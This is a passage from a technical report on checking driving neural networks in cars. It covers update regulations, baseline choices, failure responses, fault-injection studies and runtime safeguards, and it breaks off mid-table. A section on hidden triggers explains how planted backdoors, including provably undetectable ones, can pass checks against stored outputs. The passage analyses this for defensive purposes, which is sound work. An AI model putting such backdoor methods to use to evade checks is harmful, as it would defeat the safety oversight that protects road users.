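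The application also describes sending the patch to customers' cars and running it passively, so that it processes real traffic without affecting the driving. Engineers then use the recorded results to validate the patch. A behaviour-integrity check could run during the same period.

### What the update rules require

UN Regulation No. 156 (UN, 2021), in force since January 2021, requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing software updates. Its definition of software includes data as well as instructions, and an update can include changed configuration parameters. The regulation therefore seems to cover a new parameter file for a driving network.

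Several of its requirements match the procedure above. Before issuing an update, the carmaker must confirm that it is compatible with the last known hardware and software of the cars that will receive it. The carmaker must also document that each update has passed verification and validation. For approved systems with a software identification number, it must keep a register of software versions and their "integrity validation data", such as checksums and hashes. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, and it must have enough power to do so before the update starts.

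But checksums and hashes belong to the code-integrity check, and the Regulation does not require a car to store driving scenes with expected outputs. The carmaker must consider whether earlier test results still apply to the vehicle after an update, but this refers to the tests used to approve the vehicle. It is also unclear whether an update counts as failed if the network installs correctly and then fails a behaviour check. The Regulation defines the execution of an update as installing and activating it. A failure before activation would leave the execution incomplete, so the duty to restore the old version or reach a safe state would probably apply. The case for applying that duty is weaker if the check fails after activation.

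ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), the software update standard known as ISO 24089, makes the same distinction more precisely. Installation writes the new files to the vehicle, and activation makes them executable. Step 5 falls between the two because the car has to execute the new network to test it. A carmaker would need to define this isolated run in its own procedures. The standard allows this because it does not prescribe specific technologies. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, calls ISO 24089 the closest applicable standard to Regulation 156. UNECE's *UN R156* (2025), a document from the UN commission that hosts the vehicle regulations, proposes a mapping between the two sets of requirements.

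Whether a retrained network needs a new approval is a separate question. The draft recommendation on renewed certification mentioned earlier became guidance in June 2024, when the UN's vehicle forum adopted UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed that regulators focus instead on how a carmaker manages its AI models, including data, validation and change control, so that model updates would not need re-approval. The carmaker's own release tests and the checks in its cars would then matter more, because an outside authority would not necessarily examine each new network.

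A draft UN regulation on automated driving may also create a use for the test results. The UN (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. The rules require continuous monitoring and reporting of performance after cars go into service, according to UN News (2026). A record of passes and failures for each software version could be part of that monitoring, although it would cover stored scenes rather than real driving.

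### Learning on the vehicle and the choice of baseline

These rules fit on-board learning less well. Regulation 156 defines an update as a package, and a car that adjusts its own parameters receives no package. ISO's definition of software includes data that the vehicle changes while running, but its procedures also concern packages that someone prepares and sends. Because on-board learning has no release at which to approve new expected outputs, the carmaker has to decide in advance what the monitor will compare the module with.

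The monitor can compare the module's answers with a fixed baseline, which is the answer the module gave when the manufacturer approved it. It can instead record a new baseline after each change that passes, or ignore earlier answers and use a fixed safety range. Jantz and Seltzer's patent does not compare these options, but simple arithmetic shows how they differ.

Suppose a module learns from its owner to drive closer to the edge of the lane. Each of ten learning steps moves its planned position 5 cm in the same direction. The tolerance is 12 cm, and the position becomes unsafe 20 cm from the approved one, as in the earlier fleet example.

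| Learning step | Distance from the approved position | Fixed baseline | Baseline recorded again after each pass | Fixed safety range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cm | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 10 cm | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 15 cm | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 20 cm | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 10 | 50 cm | Fail | Pass | Fail |

With a moving baseline, the monitor measures a difference of 5 cm at each step and passes all ten, leaving the module's output 50 cm from where it started. The total distance can grow without limit because the number of steps is unlimited. Narrowing the tolerance to 6 cm would still let every step pass. A fixed baseline fails the module at the third step, when the total reaches 15 cm.

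In practice, the module's output also varies slightly from run to run. With the 3 cm standard deviation from the fleet example, a single test against the fixed baseline would fail about a quarter of the time after the second step and still pass about a sixth of the time after the third. Running several independent tests would reduce the chance of missing the third step, but would also stop more cars at the second step, when the module is still well within the safe range.

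A more basic problem with the fixed baseline is that it eventually rejects harmless learning too. If each 5 cm step is equally likely to go left or right, the typical distance from the start after n steps is 5√n cm, which exceeds 12 cm after six steps. A carmaker that wants its cars to learn can't treat every such failure as a danger. The safety range allows more learning, but it also accepts a sudden jump of 15 cm, which might be the first sign of tampering or a fault.

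The monitor could require a new version's answer to stay within 12 cm of the last accepted answer and within 20 cm of the originally approved one. The 12 cm limit would catch the sudden jump, and the 20 cm limit would stop the gradual drift at the fourth step. The last accepted answer has to be writable in the car, so an intruder might forge it. The manufacturer can sign the approved answer and the 20 cm limit and keep them out of the car's control, so the 20 cm limit would still apply after such a forgery.

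The car should not be able to extend the total limit by itself, even if the module reaches it through learning that the manufacturer considers useful. Instead, the car can send the learned parameters to the manufacturer, whose engineers can test them as they would a new release. If they approve the change, they return the parameters with new answers, new tolerances and a signature. This takes much more work than letting the car record its own baseline, especially if thousands of cars have each learned something different.

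## What the vehicle does when a check fails

A failed check shows that an output was outside its tolerance, but not the cause or whether the car is dangerous. The vehicle then has to confirm the failure, look for the cause, limit or stop the affected function, record the evidence and eventually restore service. A parked car can follow that order, but a moving car may have to limit the function first and look for the cause after it has stopped.

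### What a repeat can tell

The quickest way to confirm a failure is to run the same test input again. If a stray particle disrupted a single calculation, the second run will probably pass. A broken circuit or a changed parameter usually gives the same wrong answer every time.

Some faults fall between momentary and permanent. If a particle flips a bit in the stored copy of a parameter, every run that depends on that bit will fail until the car reloads the file. A cracked solder joint may cause errors only when the chip is hot, so a check repeated a minute later can pass. A sound car can also fail the check repeatedly if its rounding puts one output just outside the tolerance. A repeated failure therefore makes a momentary error unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the module is unsafe.

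Engineers have to fix the number of repeats in advance. If the monitor repeated the check until the module passed, a module that fails nine runs in ten would pass within ten tries about 65 per cent of the time.

The monitor should also record failures that disappear. At 20,000 temporary faults per billion hours, a rate within the range Saxena gives, a car driven for an hour a day would have one about every 140 years. A car that fails and recovers twice in a month therefore probably has an intermittent fault and should go to a workshop, even if it now passes.

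At 100 km/h, a car travels 0.9 metres while it repeats the check on one test image, and 38 metres while it reruns all 41 inputs of the mixed set. A fault-tolerant time interval of 100 to 200 milliseconds allows a few repeats at most, and none if finding the fault has already used up the time. The car can meanwhile take precautions that are easy to reverse, such as easing off the accelerator, leaving a larger gap and not changing lanes.

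A wrong answer to a test image does no harm itself, but the network may have made similar errors on real images. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Granted Patent For Neural Networks To Self Improve* describes a way to handle errors that a processor's own detectors catch. If the error affects data, the system marks the pending result as corrupt and lets the network continue, so the car loses one result instead of the whole function. A check against stored answers can't show which real results are wrong, so after a failure, every result since the last pass is suspect. Those results may cover several seconds of driving.

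### Finding the likely cause

Once the car is stationary, the monitor can change one thing at a time and see whether the failure goes away.

| Step | If the module now passes | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same input again | A temporary error, or a fault that comes and goes | Go to the next step |
| Reload the signed parameters and repeat the test | Damage or tampering had changed the copy in memory | Go to the next step |
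| Run the same files on a second processor of the same type | The first processor or its connections are faulty | Suspect the update, the shared software or the test data |

For a module that learns on the vehicle, the second step uses the default version that the manufacturer signed. The expected outputs recorded at approval are for that version, so it should pass on working hardware. If it passes, the learned parameters caused the failure, but the test can't distinguish tampering from bad learning. The monitor should save the learned parameters before it replaces them, since engineers may need them to find out what happened.

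### Manual driving, shutdown and reset

Jantz and Seltzer propose three responses to a failed check: manual driving, complete shutdown or a reset. Their flowchart goes straight from a failed comparison to manual driving or a reset, and none of their claims includes a step that brings a moving car to a stop. These responses are adequate for a check at startup, but Jantz and Seltzer also propose running the check while the car is driving. The table compares their three responses with two that suit a moving vehicle better.

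| Response | Parked car with a driver | Supervised car at 100 km/h | Driverless taxi in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving only | The driver can still make the trip | Works if the driver takes over in time | Nobody can take over |
| No driving at all | Safe, but strands the owner | Possible only after a stop | Possible only after a stop |
| Reset to the default module | Practical, if a new check follows | Another system must drive during the reset | Another system must drive during the reset |
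| Switch to redundant hardware | Can wait for repair instead | Gives the driver time to take over | Lets the taxi reach a safer place |
| Minimal-risk stop | The car is already stationary | Needed if the driver doesn't respond | Needed unless the taxi can safely finish the trip |

If a check fails while the car is parked, manual driving is the natural choice, but the designer must still decide whether to leave automatic emergency braking on, since it may rely on the detector that failed. Left on, it could brake for an obstacle that isn't there, but switching it off removes protection the driver may be counting on. The car should at least show the driver which functions it has disabled.

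When a check fails at speed, the outcome depends on what the driver was doing. According to NVIDIA, driver-assistance systems can return control to the driver after a failure, while more automated systems (Levels 3 and 4) must continue to operate safely until they reach a minimal-risk condition. A driver using an assistance system should already be watching the road, but a driver using a more automated system may be reading. UN Regulation No. 157 gives that driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself, unless the failure is severe. At 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres in ten seconds, and something other than the suspect module should be driving it during that time.

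The newer UN rules, which include draft Regulation No. 185, make a similar distinction. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that some automated functions have a "fallback user" and others don't. The system must verify that the user is ready before handing over control, and must bring the car to a safe state if the user doesn't respond.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which applies to fully automated vehicles, does not allow a handover to a human driver at speed. In its original wording, a vehicle with both manual and automated modes may switch between them only at a standstill. Other vehicles may allow manual driving for maintenance or after an emergency stop, but only at up to 6 km/h. The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, adapting several definitions and extending the rules beyond dual-mode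 vehicles, according to recitals published by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law.

Complete shutdown makes sense if the driver's controls may be compromised. In Jantz and Seltzer's example of an altered arbiter, the car ignores the brake pedal, so manual driving would be dangerous. If only a camera network has failed and the pedals and steering still work, immobilising the car is excessive.

A reset replaces the learned module with a default version. Jantz and Seltzer keep this version encrypted and signed, and only a secure update can change it, so the monitor can verify it before loading it. The reset removes altered parameters and bad habits, but also anything useful the module has learned. The module may then start learning again, so the same owner can teach it the same habits, and an intruder can get in again the same way.

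Resetting to the default module doesn't fix a stuck-at fault in a multiplier, because the default module runs on the same multiplier. If the default module itself contains a defect or a hidden trigger, the reset restores that too. Claim 6 of the patent treats the reset as a way of disabling autonomous operation and doesn't require another check afterwards. A safe design would run the full check on the default module before permitting autonomous driving, and would stop resetting if that check failed too.

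### Keeping control until the car has stopped

Redundant hardware can keep the car driving after a check fails. Comparing two processors that run the same network, as Tesla does, can show that one of them is wrong but not which one. Running a stored test input on both can identify the faulty processor, provided the test exercises the fault and only one processor gives the expected output. The car can then continue on the processor that passed.

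If both processors fail, the fault may lie in the parameters they share, in which case switching between them is useless. The car then needs a different backup, such as a simpler module that uses radar and can only follow the lane and brake. GlobalAutoRegs, in its summary of amendments to the UN technical regulation that parallels No. 185, lists fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems and removal of automated functions among the possible responses to a failure. The car should also test its backup regularly for latent faults. After a switch, the car has no reserve and should end the trip soon.

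A minimal-risk manoeuvre brings the car to a stop in a way meant to reduce the danger to everyone nearby. Under the 2022 EU text, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest possible place, although it may brake harder after a severe failure. From 100 km/h, the distance at that limit is

v² / (2a) = 27.8² / (2 × 4) ≈ 97 metres,

and the stop takes 7 seconds. For all that time, the car must still steer and watch for traffic, which is why it shouldn't depend on the module that has just failed.

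Where the car stops depends on what still works. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed UN guidance under which the car may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking spot. Stopping in the lane needs the least driving but leaves the car in the way of other traffic.

The test results can help choose between these options. If a car fails only a boundary input and passes every everyday scene, it might reasonably drive slowly to a parking spot. If it misses the pedestrian in a clear test scene, its backup should take over at once and find the nearest safe place to stop. The EU text allows for this distinction. It requires a minimal-risk manoeuvre when a failure prevents the system from performing the driving task, but only a safe response when a fault doesn't significantly reduce performance. The carmaker still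 has to justify which test failures belong in which group.

### Recording the failure and returning to service

The 2022 EU text requires the vehicle to record failures of the driving system, the start of a minimal-risk manoeuvre and the resulting stop. Each entry includes the date, time, position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The time need only be accurate to within one second, and a camera network processes about 30 images in that time. To diagnose a failed check, engineers would also want to know which test input was used, the actual output, the result of each repeat and the chip's temperature.

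Video from before the failure would help show whether it had affected the driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed amendment to the parallel UN technical regulation. The amendment specifies images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. If a failed check triggered such a recording, the 7 seconds before the failure would cover the longest wait in the earlier example of six test images at one per second.

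Under the EU text, a car may leave its minimal-risk condition only after self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. Passing the failed check once is weak confirmation. After a temporary error, the car can run the whole startup sequence and resume if everything passes. A broken processor must be replaced, and after tampering the manufacturer must also close the route the intruder used. If a faulty update caused the failure, the car can return to the previous version and that version's test data. If the tolerance was too narrow, the manufacturer should issue a signed correction, because an owner who could override the result could also override a real fault.

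### When a whole fleet stops

Stopping is a reasonable response for one car but can be a poor one when a hundred cars do it at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 80 to 100 driverless taxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on main roads in Wuhan. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, attributes this to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a minimal-risk response that stopped the taxis where they were. Several following vehicles ran into them. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours and could not get effective help through the emergency button or the on-screen telephone.

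When Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan, police reported no injuries and gave a system fault as the preliminary cause. Five months later, Baidu had not published the exact cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). An industry insider quoted there thought a safety self-check had probably stopped the cars. No account mentions a test with stored expected outputs, so Wuhan is not a known failure of such a check. But a fleet-wide false alarm would have much the same effect if every car responded by stopping in its lane.

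Baidu suspended its service throughout the city the day after the traffic jam and resumed it only in early August, in outlying districts. China also suspended authorisation for robotaxis for several months, until July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A fault in one company's fleet can therefore affect its competitors.

Part of the harm from false alarms comes from taxis queuing for help. In a hypothetical fleet, ten crews each need half an hour to recover a stopped taxi. If 100 false alarms each stop a taxi on a different day, each passenger waits about half an hour, but if all 100 happen at once, the last recovery finishes after five hours.

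The timing of the failures is also a clue to their cause. At 200 permanent faults per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 taxis in continuous use would have one about every 5,000 hours. If 50 of them fail the same test within a minute, the failures almost certainly share a cause, such as bad test data, a faulty update or an attack. Bad test data would be a reason to keep driving, and the other two would be reasons to stop. The cause is hard to identify from a single car's results, so the operator could compare results across the fleet. But a remote command to ignore failed checks would also be very useful to an attacker.

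An error in new test data can cause false alarms in many cars at once, and it is safer to find the error before the cars are in traffic. Operators can send the data to a few cars first, then test all the others while they are parked. An error would then keep cars in the depot instead of stopping them on the road. If many cars still fail the check while driving, each should use its backup system to leave the traffic lane where it can.

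The rules don't yet cover where a car stops in much detail. In April 2026, SAE, the engineering society that defined the levels of driving automation, commented that the UN draft doesn't require manufacturers to report a car that completes its stop in an unsafe place (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). China's draft mandatory standard, completed in June 2026, requires the car's own system to handle the situation when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网科技.

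## How much a pass proves

The check can wrongly fail an undamaged module, which strands the car, or wrongly pass a damaged one, which lets the car drive itself anyway. Passes by undamaged modules don't show how many damaged ones would also pass, so engineers damage a module on purpose and run the check on it.

### Measuring a check with deliberate faults

This method is called fault injection. Engineers usually draw the faults at random from a list, such as all the bits in the parameter file, because a network has too many possible faults to test them all. For each fault, a program damages a copy of the module, runs the check and records the result. It then runs the damaged copy on driving scenes that the check doesn't use, and compares the outputs with those of the undamaged module. Every fault falls into one of four groups.

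| | Check fails | Check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fault makes a driving output dangerous | a | b |
| Fault is harmless on the scenes tried | c | d |

Let a and b be the numbers of dangerous faults that the check detects and misses, and let c and d be the same counts for harmless faults. The overall detection rate is (a + c) / (a + b + c + d). For safety, the more important figure is a / (a + b), the share of dangerous faults that the check detects. Most random faults are harmless, so the two rates can differ widely.

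A "coverage" figure can be more flattering than either. In *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks*, Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues (2021) count a harmless fault as covered even if their detector misses it. One of their two detectors measures the share of active units in each layer of a network and raises an alarm if that share is unusual. They injected 1,000 single faults into AlexNet, an older image classifier, and 17 changed the predicted class. The detector missed 8 of those 17, but its reported coverage was 99.2 per cent. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 98.3 per cent.

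Another detector, developed at Delft University of Technology, closely resembles a behaviour-integrity check. It stores a reference image and the network's 1,000 class scores for it, runs the image again later, and signals a fault if any score has changed. In three classifiers, it detected 64 to 84 per cent of single faults in the parameters, with no false alarms. The reported coverage was 99.9 or 100 per cent.

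That near-perfect coverage is weaker evidence than it looks. Köylü and colleagues describe comparing the undamaged and damaged networks' scores on each image and judging the harm on the same image. A fault that changes an image's predicted class must also change its scores, so the detector could hardly miss it. The test in a car is much harder, because a stored image has to reveal faults that would matter in a different scene.

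### Which random faults are dangerous

An object detector can go wrong in more ways than a classifier, because it can miss some objects, report others that aren't there and still get the rest right. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (*Hardware faults that matter*, 2022) injected 50,000 random single-bit flips into three detectors, using 1,000 images from each dataset. They counted an image as silently corrupted if the number of missed or false objects changed and the calculation produced no obviously invalid number. Flips in intermediate results caused silent corruption in 0.4 to 1.8 per cent of cases, and flips in weights did so in 1.5 to 4.2 per cent.

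The study measured how much harm the errors did separately from how often they occurred. When a flipped intermediate result corrupted an image, the YOLOv3 detector lost an average of 41 to 47 per cent of the objects it had correctly found and added between 36 and 333 false ones, depending on the dataset. Faster R-CNN, which has a different design, added almost no false objects but lost 25 to 33 per cent of its correct detections. A car might brake unnecessarily for a false object or hit a person it failed to detect.

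Average precision, the usual accuracy score, was a poor guide to this danger because it pools the objects from all images. On one street dataset, single bit flips in YOLOv3's weights lowered the score from 89.4 to 34.4 per cent, although only about 3 per cent of images were corrupted. For Faster R-CNN on the same dataset, flips in intermediate results changed the score by less than 0.1 percentage points, but 0.7 per cent of images lost an average of a third of their correct detections.

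Qutub and colleagues also simulated permanent faults, using YOLOv3 and a 126-frame driving video. They counted a false object as persistent if it occupied an area in at least 10 of 15 successive frames (half a second of video). About 1.8 per cent of stuck-at-1 faults in intermediate results and 3 per cent of those in weights created persistent false objects. Those caused by faults in weights covered more than 80 per cent of the image on average. A single video cannot establish a general rate, but it shows that a stuck bit can produce an error that lasts long enough to affect the driving.

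The most harmful bit flips change a weight by a huge amount. A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fraction that sets its exact value. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, which gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flips in the fraction had no relevant effect in these experiments. A stored image should easily expose such a huge weight if the module uses that weight to process the image. Small changes from tampering or a faulty update are much harder to detect, so a high detection rate for random bit flips doesn't show that the check will catch them.

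Munir (2026) extended the measurements to other driving tasks in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino. Munir tested YOLOP, a single network that finds vehicles, drivable road and lane lines, by adding random noise to its weights in five patterns, from a single point to wider groups called "bullet wake" and "shattered glass". For each pattern, Munir sampled 385 of the 204,000 possible combinations of location, strength and random seed, enough to estimate a failure rate to within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence.

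Munir compared each damaged network with the undamaged one and set limits beyond which an output counted as unusable. For lane lines and drivable road, for example, the two outputs had to overlap by at least 90 per cent. For objects, the damaged network had to find at least 90 per cent of those the undamaged one found. The failure rates are averages over five driving videos.

| Pattern of damage | Lane lines overlap too little | Drivable road overlaps too little | Too few objects match |
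|---|---|---|---|
| Single point | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Row | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Column | 0.6% | 0% | 0.05% |
| Bullet wake | 14.1% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Shattered glass | 14.0% | 4.3% | 3.2% |

The thesis's overall totals are unreliable. In the city video, 68 shattered-glass cases failed the lane-line overlap limit, but the total for failing any limit is 44, when by the thesis's own rule it should be at least 68. The separate figures in the table don't depend on that total. They suggest that checking only the list of objects would miss most of the damage that matters for staying in lane. Munir did not test a behaviour-integrity check or let the damaged network steer a simulated car, so these are rates of output damage, not crash rates.

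### From one circuit to the whole processor

The special images described earlier exposed about 95 per cent of stuck-at faults in a graphics processor's multipliers, but that figure doesn't apply to the rest of the processor. If, for example, the multipliers accounted for 40 per cent of all possible faults, the measured coverage of the whole processor would be 0.40 × 0.95 = 38 per cent.

Even that figure gives every fault equal weight. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulated an 8-bit neural-network accelerator and flipped bits in one group of registers at a time. Faults in most 8-bit registers almost never changed the predicted class, but up to 30 per cent of faults in the 32-bit accumulators, which hold running totals, did. Accumulators are more vulnerable because they hold larger numbers and keep each total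 for longer.

The network affected the results as much as the circuit did. On the same accelerator, the worst rate was about 25 per cent for a simple network that reads handwritten digits, 2.5 per cent for a better one, and 30 per cent for a similar network that classifies colour pictures less accurately. The tests used small classifiers and temporary faults, so these rates don't apply directly to a car, but an invented example shows how such differences affect the value of a multiplier test.

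| Part of the processor | Share of all faults | Share of its faults that are dangerous | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| Accumulators | 10% | 25% | None measured |
| Everything else | 50% | 1% | None measured |

Dangerous faults make up 0.8 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.8 per cent of all faults. The test is known to detect 0.76 per cent of all faults, which is only a fifth of the dangerous ones. The true share would be higher, because test images also pass through the accumulators, but engineers can't claim the extra coverage until someone measures it.

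A pass is also weak evidence that no temporary fault will occur a moment later. At the rate used earlier, 20,000 temporary faults per billion hours, the chance of one in the next hour is 1 in 50,000, whether or not the processor has just passed. If 0.4 to 4.2 per cent of those faults corrupted the detections, as in the experiments by Qutub and colleagues, they would cause 80 to 840 harmful errors per billion hours. This estimate is rough because the 20,000 is a raw rate for a chip without error correction. The highest safety level in ISO 26262 allows at most 10 residual failures per billion hours, so cars need protection that works on every frame.

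### How many random inputs a test needs

Suppose that a damaged module's output leaves its tolerance for a share p of all possible inputs. One random test input misses the damage with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, this has to be at most 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number.

| Share of inputs that reveal the damage | Random inputs needed | Time at 30 images per second |
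|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 second |
| 1% | 299 | 10 seconds |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 seconds |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 28 hours |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion | 3.2 years |

A set of 41 random inputs, the size of the mixed set described earlier, would have only a 34 per cent chance of detecting damage that affects 1 per cent of inputs. The formula also requires independent inputs, so 299 successive frames from one drive, which show ten seconds of nearly the same scene, would not be enough.

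If a module passes on 299 independent random inputs, engineers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of inputs would reveal damage. That may not be very reassuring, because a camera network that processes 30 images per second and gets 1 per cent of them wrong makes 18 errors a minute.

A 95 per cent chance of detecting damage is also different from a 95 per cent chance that a car that passes is sound. If one car in 10,000 has a certain kind of damage and the check catches 95 per cent of cases, about one in 200,000 of the cars that pass has that damage. If a break-in at a depot, for instance, gives reason to think that one car in ten has it, the figure is about one in 180.

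Chosen inputs can detect damaged parameters much better than random ones, because sensitive images in effect raise p. With the detection rates from the traffic-sign experiment described earlier, the formula predicts that 95 per cent detection requires two sensitive images, compared with 54 ordinary ones. In practice, two sensitive images chosen at random fell slightly short of 95 per cent, because some sensitive images responded to the same changes.

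### Hidden triggers

No such calculation can find an unknown hidden trigger. The network's response to small weight changes shows which images are sensitive to those changes, but not which pattern an intruder has picked. Even if the tester knew that the trigger was an 8 by 8 patch of black and white pixels in a fixed place, there would be 2⁶⁴ possible patterns. At 30 images per second, trying them all would take more than 19 billion years. Cleverer searches can find some crude triggers, but testers can't count on a car's test set to do so.

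Sensitive images may still expose a trigger that an intruder plants after the manufacturer has recorded the expected outputs, as in the face-recognition experiment described earlier. If the trigger was planted before then, the expected outputs come from the sabotaged network itself, so it will pass the check in every car.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a trigger can be undetectable in a much stronger sense. Their method adds a hidden program to any classifier that checks the fine details of the input for a valid digital signature. When the program finds one, the classifier gives the answer the intruder wants. Only the holder of the secret key can make such inputs.

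The proof assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and can submit inputs and read the outputs but not inspect the model. It also assumes that nobody can forge the signatures. Under these conditions, the tester has practically no chance of finding even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. Expected outputs recorded from the original would therefore not help detect the alteration, however carefully engineers chose the inputs. A code-integrity check would still reveal the alteration if someone made it after the manufacturer signed the file.

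A tester who can read the model might notice the added program, so Goldwasser and colleagues built triggers that stay hidden even from someone with the full model and its training data. These constructions cover only certain simple types of model, including networks with one hidden layer, and depend on further assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to deeper networks. It assumes that the trainer uses a strong form of obfuscation, a technique that hides how a program works without changing what it does.

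A defender might be able to remove a trigger without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to do this by querying the suspect model at random points and combining its outputs into a corrected one. The guarantees require the correct outputs to follow certain mathematical patterns, for instance to be close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Nobody has shown that recognising pedestrians meets such a condition. The theorems on both attack and defence concern what is possible in principle and don't show that any production car contains an undetectable trigger.

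### Errors that the stored answers share

A module can also be wrong from the beginning without sabotage. Suppose a detector never learned to recognise people in wheelchairs. If engineers store its output for a scene with a wheelchair user as the expected output, that output contains no person, and every car that misses the person passes the check.

Engineers can avoid storing a wrong answer for an individual scene by having people mark the correct objects before anyone records the network's output. If the output disagrees with the marks, the network isn't ready for release. Deleting the scene from the test set because the network fails it would be a mistake, even though the check would then run smoothly. But people can mark only the scenes they have collected, and a gap in that collection may also have caused the network's error.

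A sound module may also encounter a scene unlike anything in its training data. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a dog crossing the road when the network's training data had no category for dogs. The network can't give the right answer, even if its parameters and circuits are perfect. They also mention an overturned truck, which belongs to a known category but looks unusual. Adding both scenes to the test set would help with the next version of the network, but there will always be others that nobody thought to include.

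### Other safeguards on the same faults

Four other safeguards work on live data and can fill some of these gaps. The simplest is to do the calculation twice. In *Autonomous Vehicle Computing System with Processing Assurance*, a patent held by UATC (formerly part of Uber's self-driving business), Hyde, Molinari and Thomas (2022) propose sending the same sensor data to two sets of processors. A monitor checks the results for significant differences, such as paths that diverge too far or an object that only one processor has found. In another version, each processor checks the other's output.

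Computing each frame twice and comparing the results can catch a temporary error in the frame where it occurs, which a stored-image test almost never does. It takes at least twice the computing power and misses errors in the network itself when both processors run the same one, as Tesla's paired chips do. Two separately trained networks might reveal such errors, but they would also disagree more often when nothing was wrong.

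Arithmetic checksums are cheaper because they verify sums of results instead of repeating every multiplication. Take an input (2, 3) and two small filters, (1, 4) and (5, −2). The filters give

1 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 14 and 5 × 2 − 2 × 3 = 4,

which add up to 18. Adding the filters first gives (6, 2), and 6 × 2 + 2 × 3 is also 18. If a faulty multiplier turned the 14 into 15, the two totals would differ. One extra filter can check a whole layer in this way, whatever the camera sees.

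Hari, Sullivan and colleagues developed such checksums for NVIDIA's graphics processors in *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020). They report that the method detects all temporary hardware errors that would otherwise corrupt the output of a convolution, and adds 6 to 23 per cent to the running time. Convolutions make up over 90 per cent of the computation in the networks they consider. The method doesn't cover the non-linear steps between convolutions, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, which need other protection. The manufacturer can calculate the filter checksums before release, so they can also reveal a weight that changes later in memory. But they wouldn't reveal faulty weights in an update, because the update's checksums would be calculated from those weights.

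Activation-range limits need even less computation. Engineers run the fault-free network on many training images and record the smallest and largest values in each layer. In the car, a value outside this range indicates a fault. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) tested this on three classifiers in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Only 1.3 to 2.4 per cent of random single-bit faults changed a correct classification, and the limits caught about 99 per cent or more of those.

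They also used pictures from traffic cameras to examine which mistakes were dangerous. They counted mistaking a pedestrian for background as critical, but not mistaking a car for a pedestrian, since that would make a vehicle more cautious. Without protection, up to 41 per cent of the mistakes caused by faulty weights were critical, and up to 78 per cent of those caused by faulty intermediate results. The best range limits reduced critical and harmless mistakes by similar proportions.

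A range limit can also correct an error by replacing the extreme value with the nearest permitted one. In an example from *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020), a fault changed a steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees, and the correction brought it back to 156.91. Across the paper's six classifiers, the share of faults that caused a wrong answer fell from 14.92 to 0.44 per cent. In its two steering networks the share fell from 23.76 to 2.49 per cent, though one of them still went wrong in 7.35 per cent of cases. The limits added 0.53 per cent to the number of operations on average. The limits work because harmful bit flips tend to produce huge values, so they would probably miss a change that keeps every value within its normal range.

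Monitors for unfamiliar inputs address a different problem, which is that even a sound network may misinterpret an unfamiliar scene. Some use a second network, trained on normal scenes, to reconstruct the camera image, and raise an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. Others look for unusual activity inside the driving network or low confidence in its output. Ferreira and colleagues reviewed this research and could not rank the methods, because experiments use different measures and reach conflicting results. They also point out that unfamiliar scenes can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. The added computation ranges from almost none, for reading a confidence score, to running the network many times.

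The published experiments used different networks and faults, so their detection rates can't be compared directly. The table compares all five safeguards on the same six problems, based on how each safeguard works. Duplicate computation here means running the same network on two separate processors.

| Problem | Stored test inputs | Duplicate computation | Arithmetic checksums | Range limits | Unfamiliar-input monitor |
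|---|---|---|---|---|---|
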